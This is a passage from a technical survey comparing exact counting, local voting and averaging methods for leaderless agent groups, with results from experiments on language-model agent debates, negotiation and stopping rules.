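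Gossip on vectors requires agents to store fairly precise numbers. In *Interval Consensus*, Bénézit, Thiran and Vetterli showed that two bits per agent are enough for an exact vote between two options, provided there is no tie. The agents only have to agree on whether the average is above or below one half, and they don't calculate the average itself.

Two bits give each agent four states: strong yes, weak yes, weak no and strong no. When a strong yes meets a strong no, they cancel and both become weak. When a strong agent meets a weak one, they swap places, and the weak one adopts the strong one's answer. Suppose six agents start with yes and four with no. After four cancellations, two strong yes states remain. As they move through the group, they turn all eight weak agents to yes.

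This method is certain to give the right answer eventually in any connected network, but it is slow when the vote is close. *Convergence Speed of Binary Interval Consensus* (Draief and Vojnović, 2012) found that if any two agents can meet, the average time for n agents is about ln(n) divided by the winner's lead as a share of the group. For the same group size, a lead of 20 percentage points takes about five times as long as a unanimous vote, and a lead of two points takes about 50 times as long. When the lead is small, few agents stay strong, so they need many meetings to convert the others.

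The number of states grows quickly with the number of options. Bénézit and colleagues needed 15 states for three options and 100 for four, and they left open whether their approach could work for any number of options. Salehkaleybar, Sharif-Nassab and Golestani (2017), in *Distributed Voting/Ranking with Optimal Number of States per Node*, found a simpler method that works for any number and needs 12 states for three options and 32 for four.

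In this method, each agent starts with a set that contains only its own choice. When two agents meet, one takes every option in either set, and the other keeps only the options in both. For example, if their sets are {A} and {B}, one agent gets {A, B} and the other gets an empty set. The number of sets that contain each option never changes.

With five votes for A, three for B and two for C, the group eventually holds two copies of {A, B, C}, one of {A, B}, two of {A} and five empty sets. A wins because it is the only option left in a set by itself. The sets keep moving between agents, and each agent remembers the last single-option set it held. With more memory, the agents can also recover the full ranking, because the next larger set after {A} adds B. Like the two-bit method, this one slows as the gaps between the options shrink.

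### The cost of an exact count

In a large group, an exact count needn't use many more resources than local voting. The table compares the approximate resources used by 500 agents that can all reach one another, when 261 vote for one option and 239 for the other.

| Method | Messages | Chance that the option with 261 votes wins |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sends its vote to every other | 249,500 | 100% |
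| Local voting with three votes | about 12,000 | 84% |
| Gossip on vectors | about 17,000 | at least 99% |
| Two-bit exact vote | about 71,000 | 100%, given enough time |

Gossip on vectors is the best choice here if the agents can reliably complete two-way exchanges. If the split is 300 to 200, local voting is right more than 99.99% of the time, so the agents have little reason to count exactly. The two-bit method then needs only about 15,500 messages.

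Newer versions of local voting are faster, but they still need one opinion to have a large enough lead. *DéjàVu* (D'Archivio, Giakkoupis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule in which an agent adopts the first opinion it sees twice. If it sees A, C, B and then C, it adopts C, clears its memory and starts again. The agents don't have to count votes or choose how many to gather. With a large enough lead, this rule is at most a constant factor slower than gathering any fixed number of votes, and sometimes faster.

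A lead on the order of √(M ln n) guarantees the right result, where M is the number of agents that start with the leading option and n is the total number of agents. If 2,500 of 10,000 agents start with that option, this is about 150 agents, multiplied by a constant. An exact count needs a lead of only one agent.

Exact counting also works on networks where local voting gets stuck. Bénézit and colleagues give the example of five agents in a line with the votes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Each agent adopts the majority view among itself and its neighbours. The second agent sees two 0s and a 1, so it stays at 0, while the third sees two 1s and a 0, so it stays at 1. No agent switches, even though 1 leads by three votes to two. Gossip on the same line eventually brings every agent to the correct vote share for option 1, which is 0.6.

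However, the exact methods have no rule for when to stop. In the two-bit method, the agents keep swapping states after they have all reached the right answer, so the builder has to add a separate procedure to end the vote.

### Sharing a table of votes

Agents can also count exactly by sharing the votes themselves. Rudin, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference*, use this method for image recognition. A Tsetlin machine is a program that learns simple logical rules, each of which votes for or against a category. Each agent has its own machine and sees only one tile of the image. For every category, the agent adds up its rules' votes to get a positive or negative score.

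Each agent keeps a table of all the agents' scores. It broadcasts its own score to its eight neighbours on a grid and passes on any score it hasn't received before. Once its table is full, it adds up the scores for each category and picks the category with the highest total. All agents then have the same table, so they reach the same decision. For one image of a handwritten 7, the scores of 49 agents totalled 187 for "7" and −106 for "2".

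Repeated messages are harmless because each score carries its sender's identity. Unlike in push-sum, a score lost on one route may still arrive by another. But each agent has to store an entry for every other agent and know how many there are, while gossip on vectors needs only one entry per category. Rudin and colleagues assumed perfect communication in their tests, so they didn't measure how lost messages affect the table.

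The time to fill the tables grows with the length of the grid's side. On a seven-by-seven grid whose edges wrap around, the farthest agent is three steps away. If all agents broadcast in synchronized rounds, each broadcasts four times under the published procedure, making 196 broadcasts in total. This total grows faster than the number of agents, because agents on a larger grid receive new scores, and so rebroadcast, more times. Rudin and colleagues estimate that it grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

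Even when the group counted correctly, it was less accurate than a single machine that had the whole image. The researchers also tested a second layer, in which each agent learned from the outputs of its neighbours' rules before voting.

| Images | Adding up scores, 49 agents | With second layer, 49 agents | One machine with the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 89.2% to 90.9% | 92.6% to 94.4% | 96.7% |
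| Clothing | 74.9% to 76.9% | 80.8% to 83.9% | 87.8% |

The ranges cover machines of different sizes. Part of the second layer's advantage may come from training, since those agents mostly made 50 passes through the data and the others made 20. Still, one would expect this improvement if neighbours can detect patterns that cross the borders between their tiles. An exact count can't recover such patterns once each agent has reduced its tile to a score.

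In a separate test, 25 agents with different sensors classified simulated data into three categories. Neural networks that each used one agent's data were right 43% to 57.5% of the time. The group of Tsetlin machines, with the second layer, was right 93% of the time, the same as a central neural network that used all the data. With nine agents in an irregular network, the group was right 76% of the time and the central neural network 80%.

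## What experiments with language-model agents show

Few experiments with language-model agents compare voting with averaging. Most compare voting after a discussion to using an agreement threshold, which ends the discussion once enough agents accept an answer. A central program usually delivers the messages, counts the votes and ends the run. For groups without a supervisor, these experiments are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how discussion changes agents' answers and how reliably language models follow a rule. In a smaller set of studies, agents negotiate a number or a shared choice, which is closer to averaging and local voting.

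The accuracy tests used models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Stronger models may argue and count better, so the causes of these effects are more likely to hold for them than the measured sizes.

### Votes and agreement thresholds

Kaesberg and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Three copies of the model debated each question, each playing an expert role that the program had generated for that question. Besides the three agreement thresholds, the researchers tested four kinds of vote, in which agents cast one vote each, ranked the proposals, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything, so the averages omit it.

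Voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher than agreement thresholds on reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks. The results on individual datasets were less consistent.

| Dataset | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Agreement threshold | Voting's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | −2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | −4.9 |
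| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | −1.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 13.1 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

The lead on reasoning comes almost entirely from MuSR and SQuAD 2.0. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the two kinds of protocol did equally well.

MuSR consists of long murder mysteries, and groups with an agreement threshold did no better on it than one agent, perhaps because they settled for an early answer. Across all the tasks, these groups stopped after 1.42 rounds on average, while voting groups took 3.38 because they couldn't vote until after the third round. The protocols therefore differ in how long the agents talk as well as in how they decide. Kaesberg and colleagues tested longer discussion before a vote only on StrategyQA, where it slightly lowered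 accuracy. The extra rounds may still have helped on MuSR.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) warns that agents can agree by coincidence and then drift apart as they continue to reason. In its measurements, agents took 2.0 to 2.3 rounds to converge on school mathematics and general knowledge questions and 4.1 rounds on competition mathematics, so ending the debate at the first sign of agreement is riskiest on the hardest questions.

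SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the text. Voting did better than agreement thresholds on the answerable questions but worse on the unanswerable ones, where stricter thresholds did better than looser ones. The size of voting's lead therefore depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains.

The thresholds' lead over voting on knowledge tasks is also uncertain. On MMLU, a simple vote scored 53.3 and a majority threshold 53.2, so the average gap of 2.3 points comes from the more elaborate voting methods and the stricter thresholds. Each figure is an average of three runs, and scores often varied by two to four points between runs.

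Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), reports the same split between knowledge and reasoning with a mathematics dataset added. It also tests a judge, a single agent that picks the final answer, and finds that judges, like votes, suit logic-based tasks. The thesis predates the paper and uses the same family of models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

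A later test on other tasks found almost no difference. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) gave three agents up to three rounds to refine their answers, then used either a majority threshold or a simple vote. They tested two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one trained to follow instructions and one for programming.

| Model and task | Agreement threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|
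| Programming model, mathematics | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Programming model, question answering | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Programming model, code | 40.1% | 40.5% |
| Instruction model, mathematics | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| Instruction model, question answering | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Instruction model, code | 34.1% | 35.0% |

The largest gap between protocols is about 1.3 points on 706 questions, which chance could easily produce. Chun and Ahmed didn't use MuSR or SQuAD 2.0, so their results don't contradict the large gaps on those benchmarks. Their agents all answered independently before reading anything from the others, which may be why the protocol mattered so little. Independent first drafts helped in Kaesberg and colleagues' debates, by up to 3.3%.

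A very strict voting threshold can stall a group. In *RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024), three GPT-4o-mini agents without a leader had to divide three kinds of goods, and each agent preferred a different kind. After three rounds, groups that needed a unanimous vote had reached 34% of the highest possible total benefit, compared with 80% for majority voting and 81% for ranked voting. The unanimity groups kept their previous allocation in 93% of rounds and had reached only 48% after ten rounds. Rankings and ratings did better than single votes in the early rounds, probably because they show how close an agent is to accepting its second choice, but this advantage disappeared by the end.

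Cho and colleagues also had agents predict film ratings. One agent had basic facts about users and films, another had the user's past ratings, and the third had the film's past ratings. The agents voted on proposed ratings instead of averaging them. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of a specialised statistical method, but got worse again in later rounds.

### Voting with and without a debate

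A debate that ends in a vote might help both by counting several answers and by letting agents revise them. To separate these effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted the answers that five agents gave before any discussion. They used seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine, and debates of two, three or five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
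|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on independent answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate without a central agent | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent | 65.5% to 66.7% | 56.7% to 60.9% |

Voting alone improved on a single agent more than any form of debate did. Debates longer than two rounds usually scored lower than two-round debates. Debates in which a central agent merged the others' answers each round did worst, scoring below a single agent. For small models at least, counting answers is safer than having a central agent merge them.

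The averages exaggerate the harm that debate does because they include arithmetic. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time, but only 76% after two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses. Without arithmetic, the vote averaged 73.2% and that debate averaged 73.4%. The results are better evidence that debate adds little than that it does harm. In a smaller test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote and the best debate were also within half a point of each other on both benchmarks.

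To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each agent as a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is proportional to that answer's number. After a round of debate, the agent adds 1 to an answer's number for every agent that gave that answer, itself included.

Suppose five agents choose between two answers, and each starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each then has a 60% chance of being right. If four of the five give the right answer, every agent adds the votes to its weights, which become 7 and 3, so its chance of being right next time is 70%. The table lists all the cases.

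| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right afterwards | Accuracy of a new vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 | 8% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| 4 | 26% | 70% | 84% |
| 5 | 8% | 80% | 94% |

The debate can raise or lower the agents' chances of being right, but their probability-weighted average stays at exactly 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. A vote after the debate is right 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote on the first answers, because the debate makes the agents more likely to be right or wrong together.

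The result requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents meet this condition if they all read one another. A weak agent improves when it reads stronger ones, but the stronger ones get worse when they read it. Choi and colleagues prove that even then, a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant on average.

A more important assumption is that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. This fails when agents can check an argument, as with a proof or a calculation. To see how much debate could improve accuracy if agents gave up only wrong answers, the researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. After five rounds, this raised accuracy on formal logic from 50% to 68% in the Qwen group. The method can't be used in practice without knowing the right answers.

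Two practical substitutes used the previous round's majority answer. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised the average score to about 76%, slightly below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

Discussion can also do more harm than the model allows. After three rounds, the Qwen group scored 67% on arithmetic, compared with 81% for one agent. In the model, a vote after debate should be at least as accurate as one agent if the right answer starts as the more likely one on almost every question. The vote before discussion was 99% accurate, which suggests that this condition was met. The agents must therefore have been more likely to give up right answers than wrong ones.

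### Pooling evidence instead of votes

Debate looks better when the agents are different models, though in one study taking more votes helped almost as much. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, combined five models from five developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. A plain vote averaged 71.7%, and a two-round debate in which each model read all the others' responses averaged 74.2%. Most of the difference came from formal logic, where debate led by almost nine points. Taking five samples from each model and counting all 25 answers, with no debate, averaged 74.0%.

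Zhang and colleagues also explain what information voting and debate lose. They use a method that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the 1950s for comparing sources of information. If someone can produce report B from report A alone, with or without added randomness, then A is at least as useful as B for every decision. Someone with the agents' full evidence can always work out the result of a vote or debate, but that result is not always enough to recover the evidence. Neither method can therefore beat an ideal decision-maker who has all the evidence.

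This limit applies to every way of combining answers, so it doesn't favour debate over voting or the reverse. But it is another reason for agents to send probabilities instead of bare votes. Suppose three agents give option A probabilities of 90%, 40% and 40%, and the rest to option B. A vote picks B by two to one, although the two agents that prefer B do so only slightly. Averaging picks A, with a mean probability of 57%.

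If each agent's probability comes from separate evidence and the options start out equally likely, multiplying the probabilities is the correct way to combine them. Here the products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B, which gives A a probability of 80%.

If three agents each give A a 70% probability, averaging gives 70%, while multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to total 100% gives 93%. The higher figure is right if the agents saw separate evidence, but if they all saw the same evidence, two of the three reports add nothing and the answer should stay at 70%. Because language models share so many errors, multiplying tends to make a group overconfident. It also lets any one agent rule out an option by giving it a probability of zero, so the program should set a small minimum probability.

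Agents without a supervisor can multiply their probabilities for each option by averaging the logarithms, using pairwise gossip or push-sum. The option with the highest average logarithm has the largest product, so the agents need to know the size of the group only if they also want the combined probability.

Zhang and colleagues' method compares each model's written answers with the options, uses a small trained network to turn the match into probabilities, and multiplies these across models. It averaged 76.3% and came first on all six benchmarks. Some of the gain comes from the trained network, because multiplying the untrained scores brought little improvement, while the network's probabilities for a single model brought part of the gain. The main comparison doesn't include a plain average of the same probabilities, so it doesn't show that multiplying beats averaging.

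### Overturning a majority

Some methods keep the vote but look for cases where the minority is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions. Each model answered independently, and then the three held two rounds of discussion. They ended split two against one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Siding with the lone agent on exactly those 175 questions would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

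It is difficult to detect when the minority is right because the odds start at about three to one against it. A warning sign justifies switching to the minority's answer only if it appears more than about three times as often when the minority is right as when it is wrong. Always siding with the minority would have lost 19 points.

He and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on 22 features of the debate, such as which agents changed position, how often agents endorsed one another's reasoning and whether the minority brought new arguments. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the same debates and ruled on them directly, it made more correct switches than the classifier, 70 in all, but it switched too often and made 94 wrong ones, for a net loss of 1.37 points.

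Mathematics had the largest gain, 8 points, and all 11 switches were correct. This fits the idea that a minority can best prove its case when others can check the steps. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the classifier made only one switch in 332 questions.

The gain of 1.71 points is probably too high for new questions, because the researchers set the switching threshold separately for each benchmark using its labelled results. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The classifier also needs the whole debate log, and eight of its features came from GPT-4o, although the gain without them was still 1.43 points. A group without a supervisor could run the classifier only if every agent received every message and held a copy of it. For most builders, a gain of one or two points would hardly justify that setup.

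### Negotiating a number

Early tests suggested that language models would average numbers without being told to. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 agents started with random numbers from 0 to 100 and had to reach the same number, with no rule for doing so. In each round, every agent read the others' numbers and chose a new one. Most moved to the average. Over 2,400 runs with two to eight agents, the final values were usually close to the starting mean, and closer in larger groups.

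Two compliant agents could adopt each other's number in every round and never agree. A stubborn agent drew the others towards its number, and several stubborn agents could split a group of ten into clusters. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were moving to 81 and moved there itself, and the others gradually followed.

The numbers in those tests didn't refer to anything, so the model had no reason to prefer one over another. When a number expresses a belief, the model's own view also affects the number it gives. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how agents revise the probability they give to a claim after hearing another agent's probability. The tests covered 45 claims and 73,080 exchanges, using eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Dhayalkar calculated the expected number from the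 probabilities the model gave to each possible digit, rather than using a single sampled reply.

An agent that averages always moves to a value between its own number and the one it hears. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updates fell outside that range. Much of this was drift that also occurred when no other agent had spoken, but 4% to 38% of all updates left the range in the direction opposite to the drift. When the two numbers were at least 30 points apart, agents moved away from the other's number in 5% to 24% of cases.

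These shifts add up over many exchanges. In real groups of 12 agents that updated for eight rounds, the average final probability that agents assigned to false claims was 14% with Llama 3.1, 35% with Gemma 2, 73% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 79% with Gemma 3. Changing the model moved the result by up to 82 percentage points, compared with at most 11 for changing the network.

Dhayalkar also simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks, using a rule fitted to the measured exchanges instead of a live model. How well the network was connected explained almost none of the variation in the final average. This departs less from classical theory than the paper's title suggests, because in ordinary averaging with equal influence, connectivity determines how fast the group agrees, while the starting answers determine the value. The main departure is that the starting answers also lost much of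 their influence. With the two smallest models, groups that began at an average of 30% and groups that began at 70% ended at the same average.

Wording also affected the result. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the simulated groups ended at an average of 30% when messages sounded assertive and 61% when they sounded hesitant. This is another reason to compute the average with ordinary code.

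### Agreeing on one integer

Language-model agents often fail to agree on a number, even when any agent's starting number would be acceptable. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents, each of which started with a random integer from 0 to 50. The agents had to agree on one of those starting values within 50 rounds. In each round, every agent sent a proposal and a reason to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds had voted to stop.

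Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement, although no agent was faulty, and most of the failed groups ran out of time. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, while the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

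The task is hard for these agents because they mostly have to break a tie. The prompt told them to look for the value that most agents proposed, but at the start few or no values have more than one supporter. Averaging usually doesn't help, because the agreed value must be one of the starting values and the mean usually isn't. Ordinary code could solve the problem in one exchange by having every agent choose the smallest number among its own and those it received. The experiment by Berdoz and colleagues is therefore evidence about what models do when left to choose a procedure, but a poor guide to how well a programmed rule would work.

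In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a combination of code and language models. Fifteen honest Llama 3.2 agents with 3 billion parameters had to agree on any integer from 0 to 50, and saw only the previous round's proposals. Without malicious agents, they agreed in six to nine of every ten runs. When a program removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent read the rest, they agreed in all ten runs, compared with six of ten without this filter. The filter works much like taking a median, because each agent sees little more than the proposals in the middle of the group.

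The filter also helped against malicious agents that proposed extreme values to split the group. With two or four malicious agents, unfiltered groups agreed in zero to eight runs out of ten, and filtered groups agreed in nine or ten. An attacker could avoid the filter by proposing values within the honest agents' range. Anand and Pappas also tested a network in which some agents couldn't receive messages from each other directly. Unfiltered groups in that network already agreed in most runs with up to four malicious agents, so the filter added little.

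### How large a group can still agree

Groups of agents choosing between two options can reach consensus only up to a certain size, which depends on the model. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent started with one of two equally good options, assigned at random. Then one randomly picked agent at a time read the current choices of all the others and chose again. This is close to majority voting without a supervisor because no agent collected the answers, but every agent could see the whole group, and the model determined how each agent responded.

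The agents tended to follow the majority, with a strength that the researchers describe with a single number, β. If m is option A's share of the group minus option B's, an agent picks A with probability

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

At β = 0, agents choose at random, and as β grows, they become more likely to side with the majority. When β is below 1, neither option gains a lasting lead.

A group needs a much larger β to become unanimous. When almost all agents hold A, m is close to 1, and the next agent still picks B with a probability of about 1/(e^(2β) + 1). A group of n agents will usually have at least one dissenter unless that probability is below about 1/n, so β has to exceed roughly ½ ln n, which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

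Most models also followed the majority less strongly in larger groups, so they eventually fell below the required level. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, the weaker models Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never became unanimous in 20 runs. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks at all these lengths, so poor counting doesn't seem to explain why they followed the majority less in larger groups.

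Programmed agents that follow the three-vote rule can become unanimous in a group of any size, because an agent that hears only A never picks B. Near an even split, the rule pulls agents towards the majority about as strongly as β = 1.5 does. But language-model agents with β = 1.5 would still pick B about 5% of the time when every other agent held A. In a large group, about 7% of them would disagree with the rest at any moment.

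*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) uses a set-up closer to Maleszka's asynchronous messages. In each step, one randomly chosen agent out of 24 picks one of three meaningless words as a label and sends it to another randomly chosen agent. Only the receiver updates its memory, which holds the last 20 labels it received. Over a run of 1,440 messages, an agent receives about 60 labels, enough to replace its memory three times. The prompt contains no instruction to agree, so if one word takes over, the cause is the model's own tendency to copy the labels it receives.

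The study by De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*, covers ten models and reports limits on group size from about 30 to 1,000 agents, according to AlphaGalileo's August 2026 release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. In a follow-up, the same team found that groups of agents that coordinate well can unanimously make a wrong decision. A strong pull towards the majority makes it easier for large groups to agree, whether or not the majority is right.

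## Check the result and recognise failure

An agent without a supervisor sees only its own answer and the messages it receives, so it can't directly tell whether the whole group has agreed. The simplest solution is for every agent to stop after a fixed number of rounds. But the right number depends on the network and the starting answers, and Xie, You and Wu (2017) point out in *How to Stop Consensus Algorithms, locally?* that no single agent knows enough about either to work it out. A fixed limit is still useful as a backstop, because some groups never agree.

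### When to stop averaging

If each agent stops once its value is close to its neighbours' values, the group can stop while some agents are still far apart. For example, suppose eleven agents in a line hold values of 18.0, 18.4, 18.8 and so on up to 22.0 degrees. Each is within half a degree of its neighbours, but the two ends are four degrees apart. In general, if neighbours all differ by less than ε and no two agents are more than D links apart, values in the group can differ by almost Dε.

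Waiting for several rounds of local agreement doesn't solve this. In an example by Xie and colleagues, agent A hears only B, B hears only C, and C hears only A. A and B start at 0 and C starts at 100. Each round, A and C move halfway towards the value they hear, but B moves only a thousandth of the way. After three rounds the values are about 0.1, 0.2 and 12.5. A has been within 0.5 of B the whole time, so it couldn't tell from the messages it received that C disagreed.

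The remedy is for each agent to send two counters along with its value:

1. The first counter is the number of rounds in a row that the agent has been within ε of everyone it hears. It returns to zero whenever this fails.
2. Each round, the agent finds the lowest counter of either kind among its own and those it receives, adds one, and stores the result as its second counter.
3. The agent can stop when its second counter reaches D + 1.

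If two neighbours disagree, a zero enters the counters and spreads, which keeps the second counters low. A count of D + 1 therefore proves that the whole group is within Dε. To get within half a degree when D is 10, the agents should set ε to 0.05. If they don't know D, they can use the number of agents minus one, which is safe but slower. The method also requires all agents to work in common rounds.

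For pairwise gossip, *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Average Consensus in Finite Time using Random Gossip* (2021) gives each agent a flag for every other agent. When two agents meet and their values are within ε, they set their flags for each other. Otherwise they average their values and clear all their flags. Once all of an agent's flags are set, it has met every other agent and been within ε of each since it last changed its value. This suits small groups, because each agent has to meet all the others. In *Average Consensus with Dynamic Quantization Framing and Finite-Time Termination* (2025), the agents round their messages to save bandwidth. They all use the same rounding step, so they can check the same condition and stop at the same time.

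### When to stop voting

A voting agent can judge from its samples of the group when to stop. Team Rocket, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Probabilistic Leaderless BFT Consensus through Metastability*, developed such a method for a payment network in which some members may cheat. In the version called Snowflake, each agent does the following:

1. It asks *k* random agents for their current answers.
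2. If at least α of them give the same answer, it adopts that answer.
3. It counts how many samples in a row have supported its answer. The count restarts at one when the agent changes its answer, and drops to zero when no answer reaches α.
4. It accepts the answer for good when the count reaches β.

One published setting is *k* = 10, α = 8 and β = 150. The 150 repetitions protect against programs that cheat. A group of honest programs needs far fewer, because if the group is evenly split, the chance that five samples in a row all support the same option is about one in a million.

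The guarantee is probabilistic, so two honest agents could accept different answers. The builder can make this as unlikely as necessary, and the risk rises gradually with the number of dishonest agents. Unlike Maleszka's procedure, the method requires agents to reply to one another.

### How to read out the answer

A user who asks only one agent for the group's answer may pick a dissenter, so asking a random sample is better. If 10% of a large group disagrees with the rest, 22 random agents will include at least one dissenter 90% of the time. If 59 random agents all give the same answer, the user can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the group holds it. The sample has to come from the whole group, because one agent's contacts may all share one view. If the answers are numbers, the user can take the median of the sample and check how far the other values are from it.

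### What agreement is worth

Agreement before discussion is much better evidence than agreement afterwards. Suppose five independent agents choose between two equally likely options, and each is right 60% of the time. If all five pick the same option at the start, it has an 88% chance of being right. The majority's choice has a 77% chance if they split four to one, and a 60% chance if they split three to two. Once the agents have exchanged messages until they all agree, a user can no longer tell how many agreed at the start.

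According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the share of independently trained models that give the most common answer can measure confidence, and a group can decline to answer when that share is low. This works only if the models' errors are sufficiently independent. Repeated samples from one model are less useful. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that when samples from an open-weight model agreed on a wrong answer, it was essentially because the model's most likely answer had been sampled repeatedly.

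The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that an outside check, such as running the code or making a measurement, is better than a conversation among models with similar weaknesses. Outside checks are most effective early. If 45% of a large group starts with the right answer, correcting another 6% of the agents puts that answer ahead. After five rounds of three-vote majority, only 17% hold it, and the builder would have to correct about a third of the group. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026), such a correction writes the verified value directly into an agent's answer, so the language model cannot reject it.

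### Checks on a finished run

A developer can check a run without acting as a supervisor, because collecting answers after the run doesn't influence it. Each agent should save the answer it had before reading any messages. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses this design for committees of two or three language models and compares each member's initial position with its final one. It also records the probability each model gives each option, which can reveal shifts too small to change the stated answer.

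The developer can then compare the final answer with a single count of the saved answers. Under averaging, the final value should equal the mean of the saved answers, within the tolerance. If it doesn't, some messages changed the total. Under three-vote majority, a win for the initial minority is weak evidence of a fault if the split was 13–12, but almost certainly means a fault if it was 300–200. In a large group, the saved answers of 100 randomly chosen agents are enough to estimate an option's share to within about ten percentage points. When the right answers become known, the developer should score both the counts and the final answers to see whether the discussion was worthwhile.

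It also helps to repeat the run from the same starting answers with the messages in a different order. This takes almost no compute if ordinary code combines the answers. Some variation in the result is normal under three-vote majority. With 25 agents split 15 to 10, for example, about one run in seven should end on the answer that started with 10 agents.

With language models, repeats need new model calls, but order can matter more. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates between a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent in all six speaking orders. The order significantly affected the agents' attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. For example, when the Republican spoke first, all the agents leaned further right in the early rounds. The effect had mostly disappeared by the concluding remarks, so debates that stop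 early are probably more affected. *When Order Matters* (2026) distinguishes the order in which agents speak from the order in which an agent reads existing answers, and cites evidence that answers placed later have more influence, so a developer should vary both orders.

### Agents that never update

An agent may keep sending the same answer because of a bug or an attack. In the earlier example, an agent that never moved from 26 pulled the other four forecasters, which started at 18, 18, 19 and 24, to its own value. The table shows how fast this happens if those four adopt the mean of all five values in each round.

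| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other four | 19.75 | 21 | 22 | 23.95 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

The stubborn agent supplies a fifth of every mean, so the others close a fifth of the remaining gap to its value each round. In a group of 100, they would close a hundredth of the gap per round and take about 69 rounds to cover half the distance. They end up at the stubborn agent's value in any connected network. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) cites proofs that one agent can bring an averaging group to any value by holding that value constant.

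A stopping rule that waits for everyone to agree makes this worse, because the group can agree only at 26. Capping the number of rounds at least limits the damage. If the agents instead exchange their starting answers once and take the mean, the stubborn agent has no more influence than any other, and the result is 21.

Local voting is much harder to capture. Let *a* be the share of agents that always hold A, and *p* the total share that hold A. The stubborn agents never leave A, so the three-vote formula gains one term, and the next share is

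3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

Galam and Jacobs derived this equation for people who meet in random groups of three (*The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, 2007). Its solutions give the support A needs at the start, including the stubborn agents.

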